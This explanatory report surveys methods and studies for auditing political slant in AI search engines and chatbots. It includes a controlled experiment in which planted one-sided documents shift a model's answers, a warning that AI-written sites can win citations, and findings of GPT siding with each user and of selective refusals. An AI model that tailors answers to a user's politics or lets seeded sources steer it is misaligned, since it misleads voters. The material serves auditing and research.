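Aral and colleagues compared Google's AI summaries with the ordinary results for the same searches. They ran about 11,400 English-language searches, first from seven countries in 2024 and then from 243 in 2025. The summaries linked to fewer left-leaning sources, more centre and right-leaning ones, and more that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates as having medium or low credibility. However, MBFC had ratings for only 18.7% of the websites in the summaries and 20.8% of those in the ordinary results, so the difference in political lean could reverse if the unrated websites lean another way. Another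 limitation is that most of the searches were about subjects such as technology, health and shopping.

AI search engines in 2024 and 2025 were usually less left-leaning than ordinary search, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as an exception. If most of the lean that Yang measured was already present in ordinary search results, the language model may have added little to it. The lean would then come mainly from the supply of news or from search ranking, and replacing the model would not solve the problem.

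#### A baseline from the population

In Iceland, Einarsson and colleagues compared the audiences of cited outlets with the general public. The University of Iceland was preparing an AI service, built on Google's Gemini, to answer questions before the August 2026 referendum on resuming EU membership talks. The researchers used a national survey to find out who reads each outlet. They subtracted the share of its audience on the left from the share on the right, and compared the result with the same figure for the population.

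The 287 answers cited outlets in the survey 153 times. The average skew of these citations was +0.17, to the right of the population's, which was close to zero. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The researchers also scored outlets as nationalist or internationalist, a distinction that matters more in a vote on the EU. The cited sources matched the population on that scale. Similarly, a scale from tenants' interests to landlords' might be more informative for Measure 7 than one from Democrat to Republican.

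The measured skew can vary between runs. In a second run, the researchers put the same questions to the same model with a nearly identical prompt, but asked it to return its citations in a structured format instead of a reference list. The skew fell to −0.01, and the model cited RÚV 50 times. The runs took place a few days apart, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, an auditor who collected citations only through a structured format could have concluded that the service had no lean.

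### Concentration on a few outlets

An engine may also rely too heavily on a small number of outlets, whichever way they lean. Auditors usually measure this with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If an engine cites *n* outlets, *x*ᵢ is the number of citations that outlet *i* receives and *x̄* is the average, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The index is 0 when every outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them. In the Measure 7 answer, the *Ledger* has five citations, the wire report four, the university study two and the party page one. The differences between these counts, with each pair counted in both directions, add up to 28. The denominator is 2 × 4² × 3 = 96, so the index is 0.29.

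Yang found a much higher concentration among news outlets.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |

Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. Perplexity's figures show a weakness of the Gini index. Its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations than Google's, yet its Gini index was higher because it also cited many outlets only once or twice. Adding rarely cited outlets raises the index even though readers see a wider range. The index also leaves out outlets that the engine never cites, so an engine that cited only two newspapers, equally often, would score 0, which means perfect equality. It is safer to report the top outlets' share and the number of outlets as well.

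Minici and colleagues counted the different outlets that appeared for each topic over a week. The average was 19.8 for Google News, 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o-Mini distributed its citations significantly less evenly than Google News.

### AI-generated pages among the citations

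Outlet ratings work best for well-known websites, but AI search engines also cite many obscure ones. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how many of the cited pages were written by AI. They put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their websites. The engines cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of the 19,154 pages where this was possible and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing.

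Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages, or 16%, as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The paper's figure for political questions is 11.1%, but that is a share of all cited pages, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they could extract text from the same share of political pages as of the others, about 15% of the political pages they could check were classified as AI-generated.

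The true figures may be higher, because Pangram missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers had prepared. But the researchers found no disclosures of AI use on the 200 flagged pages they checked, so they couldn't confirm Pangram's judgements independently.

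AI-generated pages can be accurate and politically neutral, but they complicate a source-lean audit, mainly because many appear on websites that a rating database is unlikely to cover. About 97% of them were outside the 25 most-cited websites, and two-thirds of the websites with any AI-generated page had only one. A campaign that publishes a batch of AI-written articles on a new website could therefore gain citations without affecting the measured lean.

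### Audits of newer systems

No published study seems to have repeated Yang's measurement on the systems in use in late 2026. The closest is Miyazaki and Thompson's audit of answers about the Senate races, published on 12 November. They report that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia. Yang's method would count the New York Times as centre and exclude Wikipedia because it is not a news outlet. Bovet and Makse's classification would make Grok's sources look left-leaning, although Grok's biased answers in Forum AI's test mostly leaned right.

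Other recent studies disagree on whether the user's identity changes which sources are cited. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2026) found that user profiles made little difference to the types of publisher that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited on political questions. The study classified publishers by how hard it is for an outsider to place content with them, so a model could switch from a left-wing newspaper to a right-wing one and still be citing the same type of publisher.

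*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) measured partisan balance directly by giving AI agents a pool of articles and scoring the first three citations in each answer. The agents' citations leaned further right when the user was a Republican or distrusted the media. The main score is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number cited, up to three. An answer that cites only one article therefore scores the same as an answer that cites three, if all the articles are right-leaning.

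The effects for Republicans and for people who distrust the media remained in a check that divided by three in every case. In that check, a small leftward shift for Democrats, which had been statistically uncertain, became distinguishable from zero. The main score also counts articles with misinformation or conspiracy theories as neither left nor right. An auditor who used that rule for the midterms could leave some of the most partisan pages out of the count.

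### Scoring the Measure 7 pages

Suppose an auditor uses three methods to rate the five pages cited in the invented answer about the rent cap. The *Ledger* is too new to have an audience score, and the rating panel has mistaken it for an ordinary local newspaper. The university's website has a left-leaning audience, as the medical publisher BioMed Central does on Yang's scale.

| Page | Citations | Audience rating of the outlet | Panel rating of the outlet | Position of the page on the cap |
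|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ledger* on builders | 3 | None | Centre | Against |
| *Ledger* on landlords | 2 | None | Centre | Against |
| Wire report | 4 | −0.10 (centre) | Centre | Neutral |
| Party page | 1 | −0.90 (left) | Left | For |
| University study | 2 | −0.40 (left) | Centre | Neutral |

With the audience ratings, the auditor can score seven of the 12 citations. Three go to left-leaning sources, four to centrist sources and none to right-leaning ones, which looks like a liberal bias. With the panel's ratings, 11 citations go to centrist sources and one to a left-leaning source, so the answer looks almost neutral. Reading the cited pages reverses the result. Five citations support the campaign against the cap, one supports the cap and six are neutral.

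The audience ratings fail because they leave out the *Ledger*, and the panel's ratings fail because the *Ledger* concealed its owner. If the panel learned who runs the site and moved its rating to the right, the panel's ratings would give the same totals as the page-by-page reading. An auditor who can't read every page should at least read the unrated ones and those from unfamiliar local outlets.

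The auditor still needs a baseline. The *Ledger* supplied two of the five pages the AI engine cited, or 40%. If it supplies one of the first ten ordinary search results for the same question, the AI engine has given the campaign four times its share of those results. If it supplies four of the ten, a resident using an ordinary search engine would see the same proportion of campaign pages.

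## Measuring the political slant of the answer

The politics of the cited outlets can be a poor guide to the politics of the answer. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that the think tank Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025. Truth Search, the AI search engine of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only conservative outlets, yet its answers put it on the left in both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, so the model may not have used them.

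Quizzes are a crude measure, though. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier tests, but the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused to answer. Few voters ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a list of statements anyway. Auditors score ordinary written answers by coding the stance of each one, comparing answers to mirrored questions, asking people from both parties how slanted an answer seems, or counting the parties and issues it mentions.

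### Coding the stance of each answer

In stance coding, a person or a language model reads each answer and labels it as for a proposal, against it or neutral. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, convert the labels to +1, −1 and 0 and average them over a set of questions:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of answer *i*, and *n* is the number of answers with a label. Suppose an auditor asks an engine 50 neutral questions about Measure 7, and the engine refuses 30. Of the 20 answers it gives, two favour the measure, four are neutral and 14 oppose it. The stance score is (2 − 14)/20 = −0.60.

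When an audit covers several topics, the auditor has to score each answer's political direction instead of its support for a policy, because people who favour rent caps are mostly on the left and people who favour school vouchers are mostly on the right. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how The Washington Post did this in June 2026. The newspaper asked six models political questions and told them to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both.

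Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the shares for four of the models, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists their versions. The last column is the stance score calculated from those shares, counting a left-only answer as −1 and a right-only answer as +1.

| Model | Left only | Both | Right only | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
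| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | −0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | −0.07 |

Grok and Gemini have the same score, but Gemini nearly always gave arguments from both sides, while Grok gave only one side's arguments in 73% of its answers. Grok's left-leaning and right-leaning answers mostly cancelled out in the average, so the score doesn't show that someone who asks Grok a single question will probably get a one-sided answer. An auditor should therefore publish the shares of left-leaning, right-leaning and two-sided answers as well as the score.

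OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. The 30-word limit was artificial, but Gemini fit both sides within it, so the limit alone doesn't explain the one-sided answers. For AI search, the bigger problem is that the Post used the models' programming interfaces, and Schaul mentions no web search. The answers probably reflect what the models learned in training, and the same models might answer differently after reading news articles.

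#### Human and model judges

A reporter can read a few hundred answers, but large audits need a model to label them. The Post asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, label the repeats. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. However, the stance of a 30-word answer is fairly easy to label, and a long answer that mentions both sides but gives one of them most of the space is harder.

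A model may also judge its own writing leniently. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the answers. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political issues in Sweden's 2026 election, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 146,350 texts into five stances and a separate category for refusals. The researchers had set aside 540 texts for two people to code but had not finished that check. An auditor cannot correct the score for the judge's errors without knowing how often the judge is wrong.

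### Why refusals need their own count

A refusal has no stance, but coding it as 0 makes a slanted engine appear more neutral than its answers are. In the Measure 7 example, this would change the score from −0.60 to −12/50 = −0.24. Suppose the company then updates the engine so that it refuses 40 of the 50 questions, and of the ten remaining answers one favours the measure, two are neutral and seven oppose it. Those answers still score −0.60 on their own, but with refusals coded as 0 the score is now −0.12, so the engine appears nearly neutral because it answers less often.

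Yang and colleagues therefore leave refusals out of the average and report separately how many there were. They do the same with answers that a content filter blocked and with judgements their program could not read.

Leaving refusals out fixes the average but can hide which users get refused. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about a topic such as abortion or climate change, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. GPT took each user's side, so it could look neutral if an auditor averaged its answers to equal numbers of liberals and conservatives.

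Timoneda also counts an answer as a refusal if it discusses the question without taking a position. Under that rule, the answers Gemini gave the Post might count as refusals because they presented both sides. An auditor who wants to distinguish balanced answers from refusals to answer needs a separate category for each.

Including refusals in a bias score can make the worse-treated group look better treated than it is. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows this with nationality instead of party. The researchers asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Among the actual answers, a model judge flagged bias 2.38 times as often for North Koreans as for Americans. When the researchers included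 the refusals, the ratio fell to 2.03, because the judge found little bias in a polite "I can't assist with that".

They recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the score for the answers. Refusals can also be miscounted. In a second set of prompts, a search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 refusals because Llama had used a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the refusal rate for North Koreans would have been 1.15 times the rate for Americans instead of 1.76 times.

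### Mirrored questions and the companies' own tests

A mirrored pair is two similarly worded questions that propose opposite positions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Should men and women have the same rights?" and "Should men have more rights than women?" To be consistent, a model has to answer yes to one and no to the other, so a model that answers yes to both is agreeing with whatever the question proposes.

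Anthropic tests its own models with mirrored requests, which pose the same task from opposing political perspectives. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, jokes and analyses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded how often a response acknowledged the other side and how often the tested model refused.

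| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The test can't detect a slant that appears only when the user hasn't taken a side. An engine could write equally persuasive essays for and against Measure 7 and still answer "What will happen if Measure 7 passes?" with only the landlords' arguments.

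OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. Answers scored higher if they dismissed or amplified the user's politics, presented political opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully, or refused without a good reason. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'. Emotionally liberal prompts drew the most biased answers.

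OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This rate is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased.

Both companies used one of their own models as the main grader. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models can agree and both be wrong. Some of their disagreements, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, were over pairs in which one response only said that the issue was complex. GPT-5 passed these pairs, but Claude failed them because one side had received no real help.

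Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as opaque. The criticism applies better to OpenAI, because it gave outsiders no way to repeat its test, while Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions.

#### Neither test covers search answers

OpenAI excluded web search from its test because separate systems handle retrieval and the selection of sources. Anthropic doesn't mention web search in the description of its test. Both tests therefore mainly measure what the models write from training, and they can't show whether an answer inherits slant from the pages it cites.

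The companies' 2026 election updates don't provide the missing measurement. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also tested web search with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, but measured only how often the models searched (92% and 95% of the time). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the vote, refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

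### Asking people from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. Respondents perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

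One answer that people rated as left-leaning came from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer argued for abolishing the death penalty because executions allow no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, partly because models' ratings of political slant often differ from the public's. Hall, who discloses paid work for Meta, also describes a newer round of ratings from late summer 2025, in which people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test. If both rounds tested similar versions of Grok, the results probably differ because the questions did. Grok may help each side equally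 on request but lean left when answering policy questions.

Perceived slant is an imperfect measure of bias in cited answers. Hall acknowledges, according to Harrison, that an accurate statement can seem biased to someone who dislikes it. Readers also can't easily notice what an answer leaves out. Someone who has never heard of the university study of rent caps, which found that tenants became more likely to stay in their homes, may rate an answer that omits this finding as perfectly fair.

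Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of AI answers on 20 issues. They recorded each person's position on the issue as well, because people don't always side with their party. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| Answer | Liberal side of the issue | Conservative side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
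| GPT-5.4, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give each side a short paragraph | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Grok's default answers pleased the two sides almost equally, but both sides approved of the two-paragraph answers more. Under the researchers' definition, a neutral answer needs more than equal approval. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores. A refusal might have no gap and still fail, because both sides dislike it.

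The two-paragraph format had the smallest gap on 60% of the issues. It did worst on abortion, where its approval among conservatives was 26 points lower than that of an answer that took their side. Some participants objected to any mention of the opposing view.

### Counting parties and issues

The most mechanical method counts who and what an answer mentions and ignores tone. Damião and colleagues applied it to 4,358 pages of search results and about 205 chatbot answers from the week before the 2024 European and US elections. The pages came from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and the answers from Copilot, which had web access, and ChatGPT-4o, which did not. The questions, such as "Who should I vote for?", named no party.

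GPT-4o identified politicians, parties and ideologies mentioned in the headlines and web addresses of the search results and in the full text of the chatbot answers. The researchers checked its work. For Europe, they matched each mention to a party family in the European Parliament and then to one of five groups, from radical left to radical right. American results usually mention both main parties, so they also counted issues there, using voter surveys to decide whether an issue such as immigration mattered more to Republicans or to Democrats.

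In Europe, radical-right parties and politicians received far more of Google's mentions than any of the researchers' baselines would predict:

| Baseline | Radical right's share of Google's mentions, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Results of the 2019 European election | 32 percentage points higher |
| Opinion polls | 30 points higher |
| Coverage in popular news outlets | 17 points higher |

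ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more often than polls and past results would predict, but not more often than the news media did. It mentioned the Greens more often than most of the baselines would predict. In the United States, Google mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was 62%. ChatGPT and Copilot mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public.

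These findings seem to conflict with the many studies that found a left-leaning slant, but the method measures attention to parties, not tone. A headline that calls a radical-right party a danger to democracy counts the same as one that praises it. Damião and colleagues argue that visibility can win votes even when coverage is critical. That may be true, but an auditor could not conclude from their counts that an answer favours the parties it mentions.

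The chatbot results are also much less certain than the search results. The 205 answers cover two chatbots and two elections, and only Copilot could search the web. The shares exclude refusals, so they describe only the questions the chatbots answered.

### What should count as neutral?

ChatGPT mentioned the radical right too often relative to the polls, but about as often as the news did. Stance scores also depend on the standard chosen, because someone has to decide what a score of zero means. Researchers and companies have proposed or implied at least three standards.

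Equal treatment requires an answer to give opposing views the same depth and quality of argument. This is Anthropic's stated aim, and the approval test of Stray and colleagues applies a version of it by having readers judge whether the treatment was equal. This standard can lead to false balance. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and its answer was that each person should decide. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall uses this example to argue that a model's answer should make clear when the evidence is overwhelming.

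If an answer should instead follow the evidence, a one-sided answer can be fair. The Decoder objects to the Post's analysis because some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. But people who disagree about policy often disagree about the evidence too, and much of politics concerns questions of value that no study can settle. Anthropic combines the two standards by asking Claude for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, though someone still has to decide where a consensus exists.

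An answer could also give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Stray and colleagues mention this as an extension of their method. Schaul appeals to public opinion when noting that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, although most Americans support it. This standard would give minority views little space even when they are well supported, and the same answer could be neutral in one city but biased in the next.

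Suppose a Harlow Bay resident asks whether the other city's rent cap reduced the number of homes to rent. The engine replies, "Landlords say it did, and tenants' groups say it did not." This answer treats the two sides equally but does not follow the evidence, because the university study found that rental homes fell by 6%. An answer that reports only the 6% fall follows the evidence, but a judge looking for both sides would mark it as slanted against the cap. If 80% of residents believed the cap had made no difference, then under the public-opinion standard most of the answer would present that belief, even though the study contradicts it.

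*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can approximate neutrality but never fully achieve it, since even a system that declines to act can help one side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values that matter, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

An auditor can make the choice of standard less arbitrary by checking factual claims against the evidence and checking whether answers to questions of value treat competing views equally. Stray and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by asking only about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Voters' questions often mix the two. Even a factual-sounding question like "What will happen if Measure 7 passes?" requires a decision about which consequences are worth mentioning.

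## Testing whether the sources cause the slant

If an AI search engine cites mostly left-leaning pages and gives left-leaning answers, the pages may not be the cause, because the user's wording or the model's training can shape both the citations and the answers. In the main experiment by Tang and colleagues, wording affected retrieval whether or not the researchers excluded irrelevant articles.

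Pages can also influence an answer that looks neutral. FDD noticed that answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. Those pages may have had little effect, or they may have offset an opposite slant in the model, and counting citations can't show which explanation is right.

### What an auditor can change

To test for inheritance, an auditor keeps the question and the model fixed and changes what the model reads.

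| Experiment | What a difference in the answers shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn search off | Searching affects the answer | The model may start refusing, or answer in a different style |
| Replace some pages with pages from the other side | The content of the pages affects the slant | The auditor usually has to supply the pages, so the test no longer covers the whole product |
| Remove or swap the outlets' names | The outlet's reputation affects the answer | It says nothing about the effect of the text |
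| Vary the share of one-sided pages | How closely the slant follows the mix of pages | It requires a collection of pages that the auditor controls |

Damião and colleagues tested Copilot, which can search, and ChatGPT-4o, which can't. Comparing two such products is a poor substitute for turning search off in a single product, because they also differ in their instructions and filters.

### A Japanese election and the Communist Party's website

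*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) examined AI models' voting recommendations and their sources. From 2 to 8 February 2026, the last week before Japan's Lower House election, the researchers asked five models with web search which of 11 parties a voter should choose. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched the social network X.

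Each prompt described an invented voter's gender, region and type of area. All but the control prompts also gave the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues, such as nuclear power or defence spending. The study's 36,300 synthetic voters are 1,100 profiles repeated across models and days.

The voter's opinion affected the models' recommendations far more than anything else in the profile. The models recommended the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) 37 to 98 percentage points more often to voters who opposed amending the constitution than to voters who gave no opinion. Gender, the strongest of the other traits, changed recommendations for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by at most seven points.

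This was not a general bias towards the left. When the voter gave no opinion, no model recommended the JCP more than 7.3% of the time, and three of the five recommended the LDP in 41–50% of cases. A voter's left-wing views could explain why the models recommended a left-wing party, but not why they chose the JCP. On every issue where the JCP took a left-wing position, at least one other party held the same view, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, another left-wing party.

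The models' recommendations sometimes didn't match the party's policies. In a newspaper's questionnaire, the JCP neither supported nor opposed stronger relations with China, yet GPT-5 Mini recommended it 60 percentage points more often to voters who wanted cooperation with China, and Gemini recommended it 42 points more often.

The format of the test probably exaggerated the pattern. The prompts required a single party name, so when three parties matched equally well, a model that leaned slightly toward the JCP could name it nearly every time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini also refused more than half of the control prompts, so part of the increase came from their answering more often once a voter had given an opinion.

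#### The explanation from open and blocked websites

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the pages the models could read. Major Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers, but the JCP's website is fully open and includes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, which looks much like any other online newspaper. The JCP's site was the second most cited for both GPT-5 Mini and the web-only Grok. In 42% of GPT-5 Mini's responses, party websites supplied more links than any other type of source.

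However, the study's own figures don't fit this explanation well. The second column below averages the published estimates for the 12 left-wing opinions.

| Model | Average increase in JCP recommendations | Responses with links | Responses that cited mainly national newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 29 points | 38.2% | Not stated |
| GPT-5 Mini | 53 points | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 points | 0.1% | Too few links |
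| Grok 4.1 Fast, web only | 60 points | 100% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X | 59 points | 100% | 41.2% |

Grok cited newspapers much more often than GPT-5 Mini, so if a shortage of newspaper articles pushed models towards the JCP, Grok should have been less affected. Instead it had the largest increases. Grok's links also show that an AI search engine could reach at least some newspaper pages. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citation patterns describe each model's sources and do not explain the differences between models. They did not rerun the prompts with the JCP's website removed, which would have tested the explanation directly.

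The researchers suggest that models mistake party publicity for journalism, but their evidence for this is also limited. They asked four models to label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. With search off, the models chose "news" more than half the time for only two of the 44 combinations of model and party page. Turning search on did not systematically improve the labels. The researchers also acknowledge that calling *Akahata* news is not clearly a mistake.

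### The same recommendations without search

The most informative test is in the study's appendix. On 17 March 2026, five weeks after the election, Miyazaki and Hall gave each of four newer models 100 profiles, once with search and once without. The table shows how much more often each model recommended the JCP to voters with left-wing opinions than to voters with none.

| Model | With search | Without search |
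|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of the 100 prompts when it couldn't search, so its result is unusable. Grok 4.20 may have learned the election result in training, but the training data of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended months before the vote.

The researchers had run a larger version of this test on 11 March, using all 1,100 profiles and four of the original models. Without search, the effect was as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and the web-only Grok 4.1 Fast, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

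So GPT-5.4 and Claude favoured the JCP even without its website or any other page. That seriously weakens the explanation based on blocked newspapers, at least for these models. But the figures are imprecise, because each set of 100 profiles contained only 48 voters with left-wing opinions and four with none. Even if the control results were exactly right, the four-point difference for GPT-5.4 would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so search could still have a moderate effect.

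If a model recommends the JCP both with and without search, the retrieved pages are not necessary for the recommendation, but they could still affect it. Perhaps GPT-5.4 relies on its training when it can't search and on the JCP's website when it can, and both lead to the same party. If an auditor gave it five pages that recommended Reiwa to left-wing voters, it might well change its answer.

#### Inheritance through training data

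The JCP's website could also have influenced the models during training, since a site that is open to search crawlers may also be open to the crawlers that collect training text. If models learned from *Akahata* which party opposes constitutional amendment, their recommendations would come from partisan sources even with search off.

This would be a different kind of inheritance from the one search audits usually test, and it would need a different remedy. If Japanese newspapers allowed search crawlers, GPT-5 Mini might retrieve different pages and change its recommendations. But GPT-5.4 would probably keep recommending the JCP until OpenAI trained a new model on different text.

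But there is no direct evidence that the models learned this from the JCP's own pages. The party may simply be better known for these positions, including in newspaper articles and reference works. GPT-4o Mini's knowledge ends in October 2023, so it did not learn this from the 2026 campaign. To find out which texts mattered, a researcher would need to access the training data or train similar models with and without the party's pages.

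In the study, search probably strengthened the preference for the JCP in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while training was probably enough to produce it in most of the other models. Whether blocked crawlers contributed remains untested. An auditor could test this by asking the same questions before and after a large newspaper starts or stops blocking a search crawler.

### Adding X to Grok's sources

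The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast provide a cleaner comparison because they differed only in their search sources and one phrase of the prompt. When Grok could search X as well as the web, X became its most cited site, but its recommendations changed little overall. The LDP's share fell by 1.4 points and the JCP's by 1.0, while Reiwa gained 1.9 and the Social Democrats 0.6.

Miyazaki and Hall describe this as a modest shift to the left, which contradicts the American view of X as a right-wing influence. They suggest that Japanese candidates from across the political spectrum use the site. For an audit, it is at least as interesting that the recommendations changed so little when the citations changed so much.

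The overall figures hide bigger changes on single issues. These are the increases in JCP recommendations for four of the left-wing opinions:

| Voter's opinion | Web only | Web and X |
|---|---|---|
| Replace nuclear power | 91 points | 67 points |
| Keep the current number of seats in parliament | 82 points | 62 points |
| Spend less on defence and more on welfare | 74 points | 87 points |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | 28 points | 46 points |

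Each cell compares about 300 responses with a similar number of control responses, so sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The gaps largely cancel out in the average, so an auditor who reported only the average would conclude that adding X made almost no difference, even though a voter who asked about nuclear power got noticeably different advice.

### Adding one-sided pages in measured doses

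Yang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that shows how closely the slant follows the pages, which turning search on or off doesn't reveal. They took 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and a collection of about 52,000 documents, then added short documents that argued for only one side, at doses of two, four, five or seven per topic. For each question, a retrieval system passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers calculated the stance score of the model's answers.

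The added documents were one-sided but accurate. Two people checked 252 of the 588 and found that the supplied sources supported every factual claim in them.

| Average share of one-sided additions among a topic's debate documents | Stance score with additions in favour | Stance score with additions against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
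| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no additions, the score was +0.043, so the highest dose moved it by about a third of a point in either direction. A shift of 0.33 would result if 33 of every 100 answers went from neutral to favourable.

This is strong evidence that the mix of pages can cause slant. The questions and the model stayed the same, the score moved with the additions in both directions, and each larger dose had a larger effect. The effect is less certain at the lowest dose, where the 95% interval for favourable additions (+0.014 to +0.215) includes the starting score.

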